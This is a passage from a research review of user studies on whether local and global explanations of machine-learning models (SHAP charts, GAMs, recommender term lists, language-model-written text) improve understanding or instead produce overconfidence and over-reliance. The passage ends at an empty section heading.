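Two small studies of a tool that recommends research papers are often the closest thing to evidence that local and global explanations work best together. Radensky, Downey and colleagues recruited 30 computer scientists for each study (*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*). The tool's linear model gave each word or two-word phrase a weight. The local explanation listed two to four terms that led the tool to recommend a paper. The global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to the whole feed, and users could search for 15,000 others.

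In the first study, participants spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their own. Half used the tool twice, once with local explanations and once with global ones, and the other half used it with both together. People who had both agreed more strongly that they could explain how they would like the system to change when its recommendations weren't relevant. However, neither the difference from global explanations alone (p = 0.015) nor the difference from local ones alone (p = 0.030) was significant after correction for the number of tests.

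Radensky and colleagues interpret this as suggestive evidence that both explanations together help users understand how to improve the system. But they only asked people whether they could explain it, and didn't check whether people's explanations were any good. If people with both displays felt more able to explain the system but weren't, the result would be a sign of overconfidence. People with both displays also didn't differ significantly from the others in how well they thought they could anticipate future recommendations.

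In the second study, which was meant to resolve this question, participants got feeds that the researchers had prepared in advance, such as one on misinformation on social media that recommended only papers about the coronavirus. They rated their agreement with a similar statement about explaining how to improve the system, and this time the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers had also asked them to explain to a software developer how to make the recommendations more relevant. Those explanations could have provided the missing check, but participants misunderstood the question and the researchers discarded their answers.

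Two other tasks did measure performance. In one, people judged whether each of six recommended papers was relevant and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score added the confidence rating for each correct answer and subtracted it for each wrong one, so it could range from −42 to 42. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but the score combines accuracy and confidence, so it can't show whether one group was more overconfident. Someone with three right and three wrong answers scores 0 whether they rated every answer 7 or every answer 1. The individual ratings could show whether one group was more confident when wrong, but the researchers report only the combined score.

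In the other task, a form of forward simulation, people saw three new papers and guessed how the system would rank them. One paper was relevant, but the system wrongly gave it a low rank. Again, no explanation had a significant advantage. With one of the two feeds, people who had both explanations took longer than people who had only the global one, in a comparison of 22 participants. A follow-up with time limits didn't clearly show that any type of explanation made people more accurate.

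The recommender may also have been too easy to understand. Computer scientists can usually tell from a title whether a paper is relevant, and a linear model has no interactions for a global explanation to leave out. But having a global explanation did seem to change how people used the local ones, so researchers who add a global view to a tool can't assume that people will keep checking individual cases. In the second study, people with only local explanations opened an individual explanation 9.3 times on average, compared with 2.7 times for people who had both. In the first study, nine of the 30 participants said they forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them.

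### Higher scores without higher ratings

Some local explanations help people do better on a test without making them much more confident. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) had 199 people study an algorithm for graduate school admissions. They called one of their designs a "white-box" explanation because it showed the algorithm's workings, but in this report's terms it is a feature attribution. For each applicant, a bar showed how much grades, test scores and other attributes contributed to the total, and where the total fell between "strong reject" and "strong accept".

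A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considers. The others saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions, and could either browse a fixed set or change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. Half of each group also got the breakdown. Participants rated their agreement with "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7 and answered 12 questions, mostly about which decision the algorithm would make or which change would help an applicant more.

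| Display | Test score (out of 12) | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.63 | 4.70 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.18 | 4.98 |
| Fixed profiles with breakdown | 5.97* | 5.00 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.94* | 5.34* |
| Adjustable profiles with breakdown | 7.50* | 5.39* |

The asterisks mark significant differences from the list. Overall, the breakdown raised scores by 1.09 points but did not significantly raise people's ratings. Letting people change the profiles raised scores by 2.06 points and ratings by 0.51. Trust was about the same in all five groups.

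This result is only weak evidence against the idea that local explanations cause overconfidence. With fixed profiles, the breakdown group's rating was 0.30 points higher than the control group's, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.8. That range includes the increases of 0.38 and 0.42 points in John-Mathews's experiment and the lending study, so a study of this size could easily have missed an effect as large as theirs.

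The algorithm was also linear, so an extra point on a test added the same amount to any applicant's total, and people could safely generalize from one applicant to another. For a model with strong interactions, the same chart might raise people's scores by less and leave them just as confident.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the breakdown made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was, or that the effort of reading it made them less sure of themselves. Awareness of complexity may also have kept ratings lower in Schmude and colleagues' study.

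People in the control group, who read only a list of attributes, rated their understanding at 4.70 out of 7 but answered fewer than five of the 12 questions correctly. Explanations can't have caused this mismatch, because the group saw none. People who described themselves as more technically literate claimed to understand the algorithm better but didn't score higher. Those with a degree did score higher, though they didn't claim better understanding. A comparison of two explanations could therefore be misleading if one group happened to include more technically confident people.

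### Box plots next to individual cases

Chromik built a prototype that shows local and aggregated SHAP values side by side. A colour-coded table of loan requests, like the one in the lending study, showed the local values. A box plot for each feature value showed how its SHAP values varied over the whole dataset. A wide box meant that the feature value's effect depended on something else, as vertical spread does in a SHAP scatter plot. If a borrower's SHAP value was far outside the usual range, an orange icon warned users not to generalize from it, as some people in the lending study had done.

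Sixteen people with graduate degrees explored the prototype and rated their understanding at 4.07 on average, on the same 7-point scale as in the lending study. They then predicted the model's output for six borrowers while they could still see the box plots. Of the eleven people who had rated their understanding at 4 or higher, only six did better than guessing. Chromik had chosen borrowers with at most two unusual SHAP values, so the test should have suited people who relied on the box plots.

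The average rating was lower than the ratings either group in the lending study gave after exploring individual explanations. The box plots may have made people more modest, perhaps because they showed how much the effects vary or because they were hard to read. Only six of the 16 participants knew how to read a box plot beforehand. But the two studies used different models, tests and participants, and the prototype study had no comparison group. At most, its results show that some people can remain overconfident even when a display includes the spread of the SHAP values and warns them about outliers.

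Few of these experiments measured both understanding and confidence in a way that allows a comparison between local and aggregated explanations:

| Study | Measure of understanding | Measure of confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues, house prices | Noticing that a model was biased | None; people rated their trust in the model | Aggregated explanations did better than individual ones, but perhaps no better than a plain table |
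| Schrouff and colleagues | Predicting whether a model would choose "zebra" | None reported | Aggregated explanations didn't help; adding individual ones did |
| Septon and colleagues | Ranking an agent's priorities | Rating of each answer from 1 to 5 | Local explanations improved answers but not confidence; selecting important cases helped less |
| Radensky and colleagues, first study | None | Stated ability to explain how the system should change | Higher with both explanations, but not after correction |
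| Radensky and colleagues, second study | Judging papers and predicting how the system would rank them | Rating of each relevance judgement, reported only as part of a combined score | No significant differences in scores |
| Cheng and colleagues | Twelve questions about an admissions algorithm | Self-rated understanding from 1 to 7 | Individual breakdowns raised scores but not ratings; no aggregated explanation |
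| Chromik | Predicting the risk of six borrowers | Self-rated understanding from 1 to 7 | Five of the 11 people who gave themselves at least a 4 did no better than guessing; no comparison group |

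## Experiments on following a model when it is wrong

Believing that they understand a model is only one of several reasons people may copy its wrong answers. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) write that over-reliance is commonly blamed on the illusion of explanatory depth, and they cite the lending study for this. But that study, by Chromik and colleagues, tested whether people could predict the model, not whether they followed its mistakes.

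### Why people copy wrong answers

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) argue for the link most directly in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. Participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group of 61 people saw only the advice. Another 61 also had a dashboard where they could open SHAP values, counterfactuals, a what-if tool, a path through a decision tree and curves of each feature's overall effect.

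| Average | Advice only | Advice and dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86%* |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing at first | 31% | 57%* |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29%* |
| Adopted the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% |

The asterisks mark significant differences. The dashboard made people much more likely to abandon a right answer, even though it included a global view of the model.

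He and colleagues reason that the illusion of explanatory depth may be the cause. They found that people who rated their understanding and trust higher also tended to rely on the model more. However, people generally inclined to trust automation rated their understanding higher, and the same inclination could have made them follow the advice. The researchers also compared these ratings only among groups that had explanations, so the comparison can't show that explanations raised the ratings.

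Deference is another possible cause. It would have been sensible here, because anyone who copied all the model's answers would have got 70% right, more than either group got. A person can know that they don't understand a model and still expect it to judge loans better than they do.

Haste probably matters more in other experiments than in this one, since the dashboard group took 34 minutes on average and the advice-only group took 22. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, reduced over-reliance by making people engage more thoughtfully with a model's advice and explanations. If thinking harder prevents some of the copying, inattention may have caused that part.

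Also, people who seem to copy a model sometimes reach the same answer on their own. In *Why not both?*, people reported relying little on the model in 29% of the trials where they agreed with it. An experiment can separate these cases from real copying only if it records people's decisions before showing them the advice.

Overconfidence can also make people follow a model less. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. They were overconfident about doing the task rather than about understanding the model, but someone who overrates their understanding of a model might similarly think they can spot its mistakes and overrule it when it is right. A low rate of following the model therefore doesn't show that people judge their understanding of it correctly.

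Explanations don't always make people follow wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Loan and hiring decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, tried to compare local and global explanations directly. They reanalysed data from 242 participants in two of their own experiments. In one, people accepted or rejected loan applications from the same public dataset that Chromik and colleagues used. In the other, they screened job applicants. Participants saw the model's recommendation and confidence, along with either a SHAP-style explanation or one that Cau and Spano call "model-centric".

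When the model was right, people with local explanations were more likely to decide correctly (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.03). The regression coefficients imply an increase in correct decisions from about 49% to 59% when the model's stated confidence was low, and from 73% to 81% when it was high. High stated confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision, a larger effect than that of the type of explanation.

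When the model was right, agreeing with it and deciding correctly were the same thing. An explanation that only made people more compliant would therefore have led to more correct decisions, so the cases where the model was wrong matter more.

Cau and Spano looked at 133 decisions in which the model was both wrong and unsure. They divided participants by *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Participants who saw local explanations copied the model less if their need for cognition was low and more if it was high. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.041).

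Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may study a local explanation more closely and convince themselves that the model's answer is right. This would be close to the overconfidence this report examines, because the explanation would make a wrong answer seem well founded. But the reanalysis has no measure of how well people thought they understood the model, so it can't test the idea.

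### Problems with the reanalysis

The copying rates given in the text are hard to square with the regression table. The table's baseline is for people in the hiring task with a low need for cognition and a model-centric explanation. Its value of 1.44 corresponds to odds of 4.22 to 1, or about 81%. Adding the other coefficients gives the rest of the last column:

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Copying rate in the text | Rate implied for hiring |
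|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

The rates in the text could be averages over both tasks, but only if few of the 133 decisions were about hiring and people copied the model much less often in the loan task. The table has no coefficient for the loan task, so readers can't check this. Both columns show the same pattern, but their rates of copying are very different.

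The sample is also small for an effect this complicated. If the four groups were equal in size, each would contain about 33 decisions, and the drop from 28% to 11% would be from about nine copied answers to four. The effect of local explanations among people with a low need for cognition was not significant by itself (p = 0.10). The paper also describes the division into high and low scorers inconsistently, once as a split at the median and once as a comparison of the "tails", which would leave out people in the middle.

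A more basic problem is that the loan task didn't compare a local explanation with a global one. Its "model-centric" explanation was an Anchor, a type of if-then rule. The software generated a new rule for each loan request (Cau and Spano, 2025, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*). The display showed what share of applicants the rule covered, which is some information about the wider model, but researchers usually class such rules as local.

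The hiring task is closer to the intended comparison, though its global explanation may not have been purely global. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, list four types of explanation in the original experiment: a local one, statistics about the training data, a combination of local and global explanations of the model, and a hybrid. The combination seems the best match for the reanalysis's "global" group. If so, people in both groups could see local explanations, but only on request.

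That experiment found no significant differences in accuracy or over-reliance between the four types, or between people with high and low need for cognition. The original loan experiment had 288 participants in six groups, and its SHAP group was not significantly more accurate than the others after correction for multiple tests. Need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy there either. Each person saw only one loan application on which the model was wrong and unsure, so the loan task's share of the 133 decisions may reflect something unusual about a single applicant.

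In the loan experiment, participants found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP values. Yet in a follow-up analysis, counterfactuals, not SHAP values, made people more likely to follow correct recommendations. This suggests that the perceived clarity of explanations may not be the main reason people follow a model.

### Showing how often the model is right

An aggregated display can also summarize a model's track record instead of its reasoning. *Why not both?* tested this with 112 people (the abstract gives 120), who judged whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. They answered alone, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. The four groups got increasing amounts of help:

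- The first group saw only the prediction.
- The second also saw the probability that the model gave it.
- The third also saw the model's recall for each income class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model identifies correctly.
- The fourth also saw local and global SHAP values.

Seeing the model's recall changed how often unsure participants switched to its prediction when it was confident. People who saw recall switched to a prediction of "less than $100,000" 89% of the time, compared with 60% in the second group. For predictions of "more than $100,000", where the model's recall was worse, they switched 41% of the time, compared with 57%. Papantonis and Belle, who ran the experiment, see this as a benefit of combining information about one case with information about the whole population.

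But recall doesn't measure how often a given prediction is right, although the paper interprets it that way. Suppose a model correctly identifies 91% of lower earners and 60% of higher earners, and there are 50 people in each group. It will predict "more" for 30 higher earners and about 5 lower earners, so that prediction is right about 87% of the time. It will predict "less" for about 45 lower earners and 20 higher earners, so that prediction is right about 69% of the time. "More" is therefore the safer prediction to follow, even though its recall is lower.

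Half the people in the test cases were higher earners, as in this example, so recall may have pushed participants the wrong way. When people in the third group changed their answers, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 67% in the second group. Both figures come from few switches, and the researchers didn't test the difference. Still, a figure for the whole population can mislead people about a single case, just as a bar chart of average SHAP values can.

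The experiment also recorded how well people thought they understood the model's decision-making. People with explanations rated their understanding higher than the second and third groups did, but not significantly higher than people who had seen only predictions. In the test afterwards, 64% of the explanation group could name the most important feature for a particular person, and nobody in the other groups could. The clearest overconfidence was therefore among people who had seen only predictions. The researchers suggest that seeing the model's uncertainty made the second and third groups more modest.

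Ratings of understanding did not track how often people relied on the model. After disagreeing with the model, people who saw explanations switched to its answer 34% of the time, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 50% for people who saw only predictions. Ratings of understanding also rose by 6.7% when the model was confident, which suggests that people partly mistook a confident prediction for one they understood.

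When both the participant and the model were confident, people with explanations became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's help. This was the only sign of over-reliance, and the researchers suggest too much information as another possible cause. Everyone in this group saw local and global SHAP values together, so it's impossible to tell whether either kind was responsible.

### Trusting or correcting a whole model

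Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) also combined local and global views in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, but they measured trust rather than reliance. Their 196 participants imagined choosing software to recognize handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a map of the whole dataset that marked where a model was uncertain, and examples of digits it classified with high or low certainty.

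People who saw the maps compared two models with the same accuracy figures and trusted the more certain one more. The researchers count this as successful trust calibration, meaning people's trust matched how trustworthy the models were. That is partly fair, because the maps' uncertainty measure included how easily a manipulated image could fool the model. But a model can be more certain without being right more often, and participants never had to accept or reject the models' answers.

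The maps didn't significantly change people's trust in the explanations or their satisfaction with them. When people were asked what had decided their judgement of the models, 36 named the overall amount of uncertainty and 29 named the individual examples. Many people who could see both views apparently gave most weight to one, as most of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did with their three explanations.

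Kruschel and colleagues had a more encouraging result with global explanations. They deliberately trained a model on too little data, so it made implausible predictions about bike rentals, such as higher demand in strong wind. The 42 participants saw plots of how each feature contributed to the predictions across its range. After 16 practice rounds with feedback, their average error in predicting rentals for new cases was 99 bikes, compared with the model's 121.

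These people clearly didn't just copy the model. They also correctly answered 48% of the questions about how it worked (guessing would give 20%), and 33% of the time they correctly picked out the regions where it did badly (guessing would give 17%). But the researchers had warned them that the model was imperfect, half the practice cases showed it failing, and anyone can guess that fewer people cycle in strong wind. Nobody did the task without the plots, so we can't rule out that the plots helped little.

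*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports similarly divided results from other research. Some studies found that global explanations helped people avoid trusting a model too much, while others found that the explanations only added work. The benefits appeared in tasks such as predicting reoffending, where people can't easily check the answer. Global explanations made no difference when people could read a text and judge for themselves.

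## Studies of machine-learning practitioners

Most participants in the experiments described so far had little or no training in machine learning. Some people who build models for a living recognize how little a few explained cases can show about a model, but many also accept charts that they can't explain, including global ones.

### Problems hidden in census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work. They then built six common problems into a task that used the same census income data as Okeson and colleagues.

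Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model in a notebook and answered ten questions, six of them about these problems. Five had SHAP explanations of a model built from decision trees. The other six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and is simple enough to read directly. Everyone got a printed tutorial.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | People who noticed |
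|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into four bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
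| Too few cases | A request to improve the model from explanations of 20 mistakes | 8 of 11 |

On average, people noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Almost anyone could guess without a chart that a model of 1994 incomes is out of date. People noticed the four problems in the data itself in only 11 of 44 possible cases.

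Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Their average confidence fell below 5 on only one question, which asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 mistakes. Those explanations were local, so the practitioners were least confident when they had to generalize from a few individual cases. Xuan and colleagues' interviewees, who had no machine-learning training, generalized from a single applicant without hesitation. Expertise may explain the difference, but so may the question, since it is obviously hard to fix a whole model from 20 cases.

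People were less cautious with global charts. The faulty ages produced a spike at 38 in the chart of age's effect across all cases. One GAM user accepted the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found they agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the comparison used the same faulty data, so it couldn't have exposed the problem.

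All eleven people had local explanations, a global ranking of the features, and a chart of each feature's effect across the data, and they needed all three to answer the questions. The study therefore can't show that local explanations caused the misplaced confidence, but it shows that global charts didn't prevent it.

Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed there was a reason for showing them. Sloman and Rabb found something similar with natural phenomena.

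### Explanations with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools. For 97 of them, they rearranged the feature names in the global ranking and the local explanations so that the least influential features appeared most important.

People who saw these nonsensical explanations were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to what the charts showed. But they were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and just as willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group expressed suspicion. One person with scrambled SHAP charts wrote that a college education, a full-time job and marriage indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

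About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model. Kaur and colleagues see this as a bias, because many people relied on intuition or felt confident simply because there were charts. But willingness to deploy is an imperfect measure of overconfidence, because the models were about 90% accurate and someone could reasonably want to try an accurate model while doubting its explanations.

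The survey also asked people what the scores on each chart meant:

| Description of the scores | Local explanation | One feature's effect across the data | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many respondents thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. Respondents did worst on the global ranking, which fewer than 4% could describe even partly. The survey took 44 minutes on average, so fatigue may explain why some repeated the axis title, but it wouldn't explain the many wrong descriptions.

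However, participants who felt surer that they understood the charts did better on four multiple-choice questions about reading them (a correlation of 0.49). One question asked for the third most important feature, which anyone can find by counting bars without knowing what the bars measure. Participants may have been right to feel confident about reading the charts, without noticing that they didn't know what the numbers meant.

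People who had used machine learning for longer were slightly less confident in the explanations and the model, and less willing to deploy it. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in the first and 7% in the second.

### Fraud experts and conflicting explanations

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) studied experts using explanations of a model from their own workplace. The Dutch insurer Achmea had trained the model on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, 129 of them labelled as fraudulent. The model combined 50,000 decision trees and gave the company's fraud team only a score for each policy.

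The researchers built dashboards that explained individual policies in three ways. One display showed how much each feature had contributed to the score, another showed how the score would change as one feature varied, and a third gave if-then rules that applied to that policy and similar ones. The three methods identified different features as important.

This didn't bother the five fraud experts who saw the results, or the company's data science teams. They trusted the explanations and "did not question their validity, even when provoked". The fraud experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. They liked the rules best because they found them clear and concise. Collaris and colleagues suspected an illusion of explanatory depth.

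That may be right, but the paper reports no ratings of understanding and no test. The conflict also didn't prove any of the explanations wrong. A feature can contribute a lot to a score even if changing it alone would make little difference, and an expert who knew this would have had no reason to object. But the paper gives no sign that the experts reasoned this way.

This is the clearest case of practitioners trusting local explanations specifically too much, but it doesn't show that a global view would have made them more careful. Collaris and colleagues warned that experts might assume a local explanation applied to other policies, but also that averages would hide the model's several "strategies" for detecting fraud.

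Their later paper, *RATE-Analytics* (Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk, 2024), gives some support to more detailed aggregated displays. It describes a plot that shows how a feature's contribution changes with its value across all cases, much as a SHAP scatter plot does. In a survey, 22 machine-learning professionals and visualization experts answered more accurately, more confidently and faster with this plot than with earlier charts. Some of the extra confidence was therefore justified, but a rise in both accuracy and confidence doesn't show which rose more, or how sure people were of their wrong answers.

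*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) reports that SHAP explanations of individual predictions didn't seem to improve experts' decisions on their own. It therefore proposes showing experts the most similar past cases and their outcomes.

### How much experience helps

In a preregistered experiment for *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. Twenty-five got an ordinary notebook without ready-made explanations. The rest had GAM charts, SHAP charts, or one of two interactive dashboards. All four offered both local and global views.

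People with the ordinary notebook took about 20 minutes on average and got 59% of the answers right. The groups with explanation tools took 3 to 5 minutes and got 41–44% right. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools encouraged people to settle for answers that seemed good enough.

The scores are worse than they look because random guessing would get 40% right, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. People with explanations may have been misled by plausible wrong answers, as Kaur and colleagues believe, but some may not have tried. The researchers recruited partly through social media and paid each person $25. Random assignment should have spread careless participants evenly across the groups, but if more of them dropped out of the group with the harder task, the people left in that group would have been unusually diligent.

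The group with the ordinary notebook could also get explanations, because the notebook included code for ranking the features and one of the hints showed a local explanation. They used about three of the five hints on average, twice as many as people with GAM or SHAP charts. The experiment therefore mainly compares explanations that people had to seek out with explanations already on the screen.

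People with the ordinary notebook were also less confident in their answers. Across all 119 participants, lower confidence was associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.25), the reverse of the pattern in the 2020 survey. The survey tested whether people could read the charts, while these questions tested whether they could draw conclusions about the data and the model. People may be better at judging whether they have read a chart correctly than whether their conclusions follow from it. But the negative correlation could also come entirely from the difference between groups, if having to work harder made people with the ordinary notebook both more accurate and less confident.

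Prior experience made people only slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer that looked right on the chart.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. They first advertised on public forums and got 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of these participants knew much less than their scores indicated and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts.

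The new participants explored a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, with SHAP charts and a tutorial, and then answered ten questions:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in answers (out of 7) | 5.95 | 6.1 |

With so few participants, the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. But there is no sign that the experts judged themselves more accurately. Neither group was obviously overconfident, since confidence of about 6 out of 7 isn't clearly too high for people who get three-quarters of the answers right.

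Novices studied the charts closely and treated them as the truth, while experts skimmed them, checked claims with their own code and often ignored SHAP altogether. Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told these apart. The experts' scepticism kept them from believing everything they saw, but it also made them miss useful warnings.

Novices, who were the most inclined to believe a chart, preferred simple bar charts, which leave out the most information. Some experts called these charts "too simplistic" or "potentially biased". More detailed charts can also mislead. One novice misremembered a plot of the whole dataset as showing that men were more likely to survive, when women were, and decided that an individual passenger's prediction fitted this pattern.

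All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts were fairly early in their careers. The findings may not apply to people who have spent decades building models.

### One ranking or several

Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers, who already knew that averages can mislead. All ten still used rankings based on average attributions in their work. They used them to check whether a model relied on sensible features, decide which features to study further, and explain the model to other people. One called them "somewhat arbitrary" but found them useful as a basic check.

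For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and concluded that people in different roles work out together what a model means. A developer's doubts may not reach the people who are shown a chart. For example, a developer who knows that capital gains matter for only a few people might present a bar chart to a manager who takes it to describe everyone.

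Seven of the ten developers returned for a second interview. They first saw a notebook with the usual ranking, a scatter plot for each feature, and a plot of all the SHAP values. Okeson and colleagues asked what the model had learned, how they would explain this to someone who wasn't a developer, and how they would start debugging the model. The developers then answered the same questions with a second notebook, which added three more rankings:

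- the range of each feature's SHAP values
- the same range without the highest and lowest 5% of values
- how often the feature was among the three most important for a case

With the first notebook, most developers talked about the few features at the top of the usual ranking. With the second, they began to doubt their answers. One developer, who no longer knew which ranking to trust, said, "Now I'm a little hesitant." Another said that the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" for the importance of each feature.

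The scatter plots had shown from the start how much each feature's effect varied, but the developers gave simple answers until they saw the extra rankings. So a detailed display may do little to reduce overconfidence if there is a simpler chart next to it. One developer said that the new bar charts contained similar information to the existing plots but were much easier to read.

Five of the seven looked into why the rankings disagreed, or said they would. One traced a disagreement about capital gains to outliers. Another used the top-three ranking to find patients whose diastolic blood pressure was recorded as below 20, probably because the value was missing or mistyped. So the extra rankings helped people find specific problems as well as making them less sure of themselves.

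When the rankings agreed, they had the opposite effect. Three developers looked for features that ranked high on every list, and one became "rather confident" that the model had mainly learned about age. Agreement between the rankings is weaker support than it seems, because all four summarize the same SHAP values. In the earlier example of two models with identical explanations for one case, each of the four rankings would be the same for both models, even though one model depends entirely on an interaction and the other has none.

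These results suggest that a single simple summary can make people overconfident, whether it describes one case or thousands. A bar chart of averages simplifies the whole model, just as a short list of feature effects simplifies the prediction for one loan applicant. Several summaries that disagree may make people less confident.

But disagreement between explanations only helps if people notice it and think it matters. The experts at Achmea also saw explanations that disagreed, yet they kept trusting them. Their explanations came in three different formats, whereas the developers saw the same kind of bar chart four times, with features visibly changing places. The developers also knew SHAP well and had to answer the same questions again. Any of these differences could explain why only the developers had doubts.

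The interviews can't settle this. They covered only seven developers, all experienced with such tools, and everyone saw the single ranking first. Asking people the same questions twice can make them think their first answers weren't good enough, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing new rankings. The researchers also hoped the extra rankings would make people less confident, which may have influenced how they interpreted the interviews.

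Time is a practical obstacle to using the extra rankings. One developer said people in industry are often "strapped for time" and might not explore them. Okeson and colleagues note that this problem might ease with practice, since the developers were using the rankings for the first time.

### Why lower confidence isn't enough

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a developer makes ten claims about a model and is 90% sure of each, but only six are correct. If extra rankings lower the developer's confidence to 60%, it matches their accuracy. But if the rankings also confuse the developer so much that only three of ten new claims are correct, the developer is still overconfident by 30 percentage points. If nine of the original claims had been correct, a drop to 60% would make the developer underconfident, and they might waste time rechecking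 a model they already understand.

Even when average confidence matches accuracy, a developer who is 60% sure of all ten claims doesn't know which six to rely on. Developers would benefit more from becoming less sure of their wrong claims while staying sure of the right ones. There are hints of this in the interviews, where one developer became surer about age and another became less sure about capital gains. But Okeson and colleagues didn't check whether the developers' claims were correct, so nobody knows whether the claims they doubted were usually wrong.

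An experiment could ask developers to judge statements about a model and rate their confidence in each answer, then do both again. All of them would see the same single ranking both times, but half would also see the extra rankings the second time. If the extra rankings improved calibration, the confidence of the developers who saw them would drop mainly for the answers they got wrong.

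## Explanations worded by language models

Most of the explanations discussed so far came from fixed calculations on fairly small models. Language models now write explanations too, either by putting another model's chart into words or by giving reasons for their own answers. Their text is usually easier to read than a chart but isn't necessarily accurate. A SHAP value follows from a formula, whereas the reasons a language model gives may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

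### Text beside a chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from different applications, such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without text and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. About half saw the charts with text first. The model wrote each text from an image of the chart and some details about the task.

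On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and average trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 of the 128 people passed all the attention checks, but the increases were about the same among those 75.

A rise in perceived understanding shows overconfidence only if actual understanding does not rise to match, and this study did not test actual understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, but it may also have helped people understand.

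Other evidence is mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) cite work in which people tended to understand a model much better from a language model's account of the SHAP values than from the values themselves.

He and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in their loan experiment. One group of 61 people could question GPT-4, which drew on the same kinds of explanation as the dashboard. They rated the explanations about as clear, complete and useful as the other groups did. But the features they named as most important to their own decisions matched the SHAP ranking less well than those named by people who used the dashboard or a simpler chatbot. This could be a sign of overconfidence, but the measure is indirect, because someone can understand a model and still disagree with it.

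The texts in Truss and colleagues' study also included more than explanations. The one for the circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised the share of defects inspectors caught from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust the model more, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the model works. Yet perceived understanding rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points.

### Local and global charts

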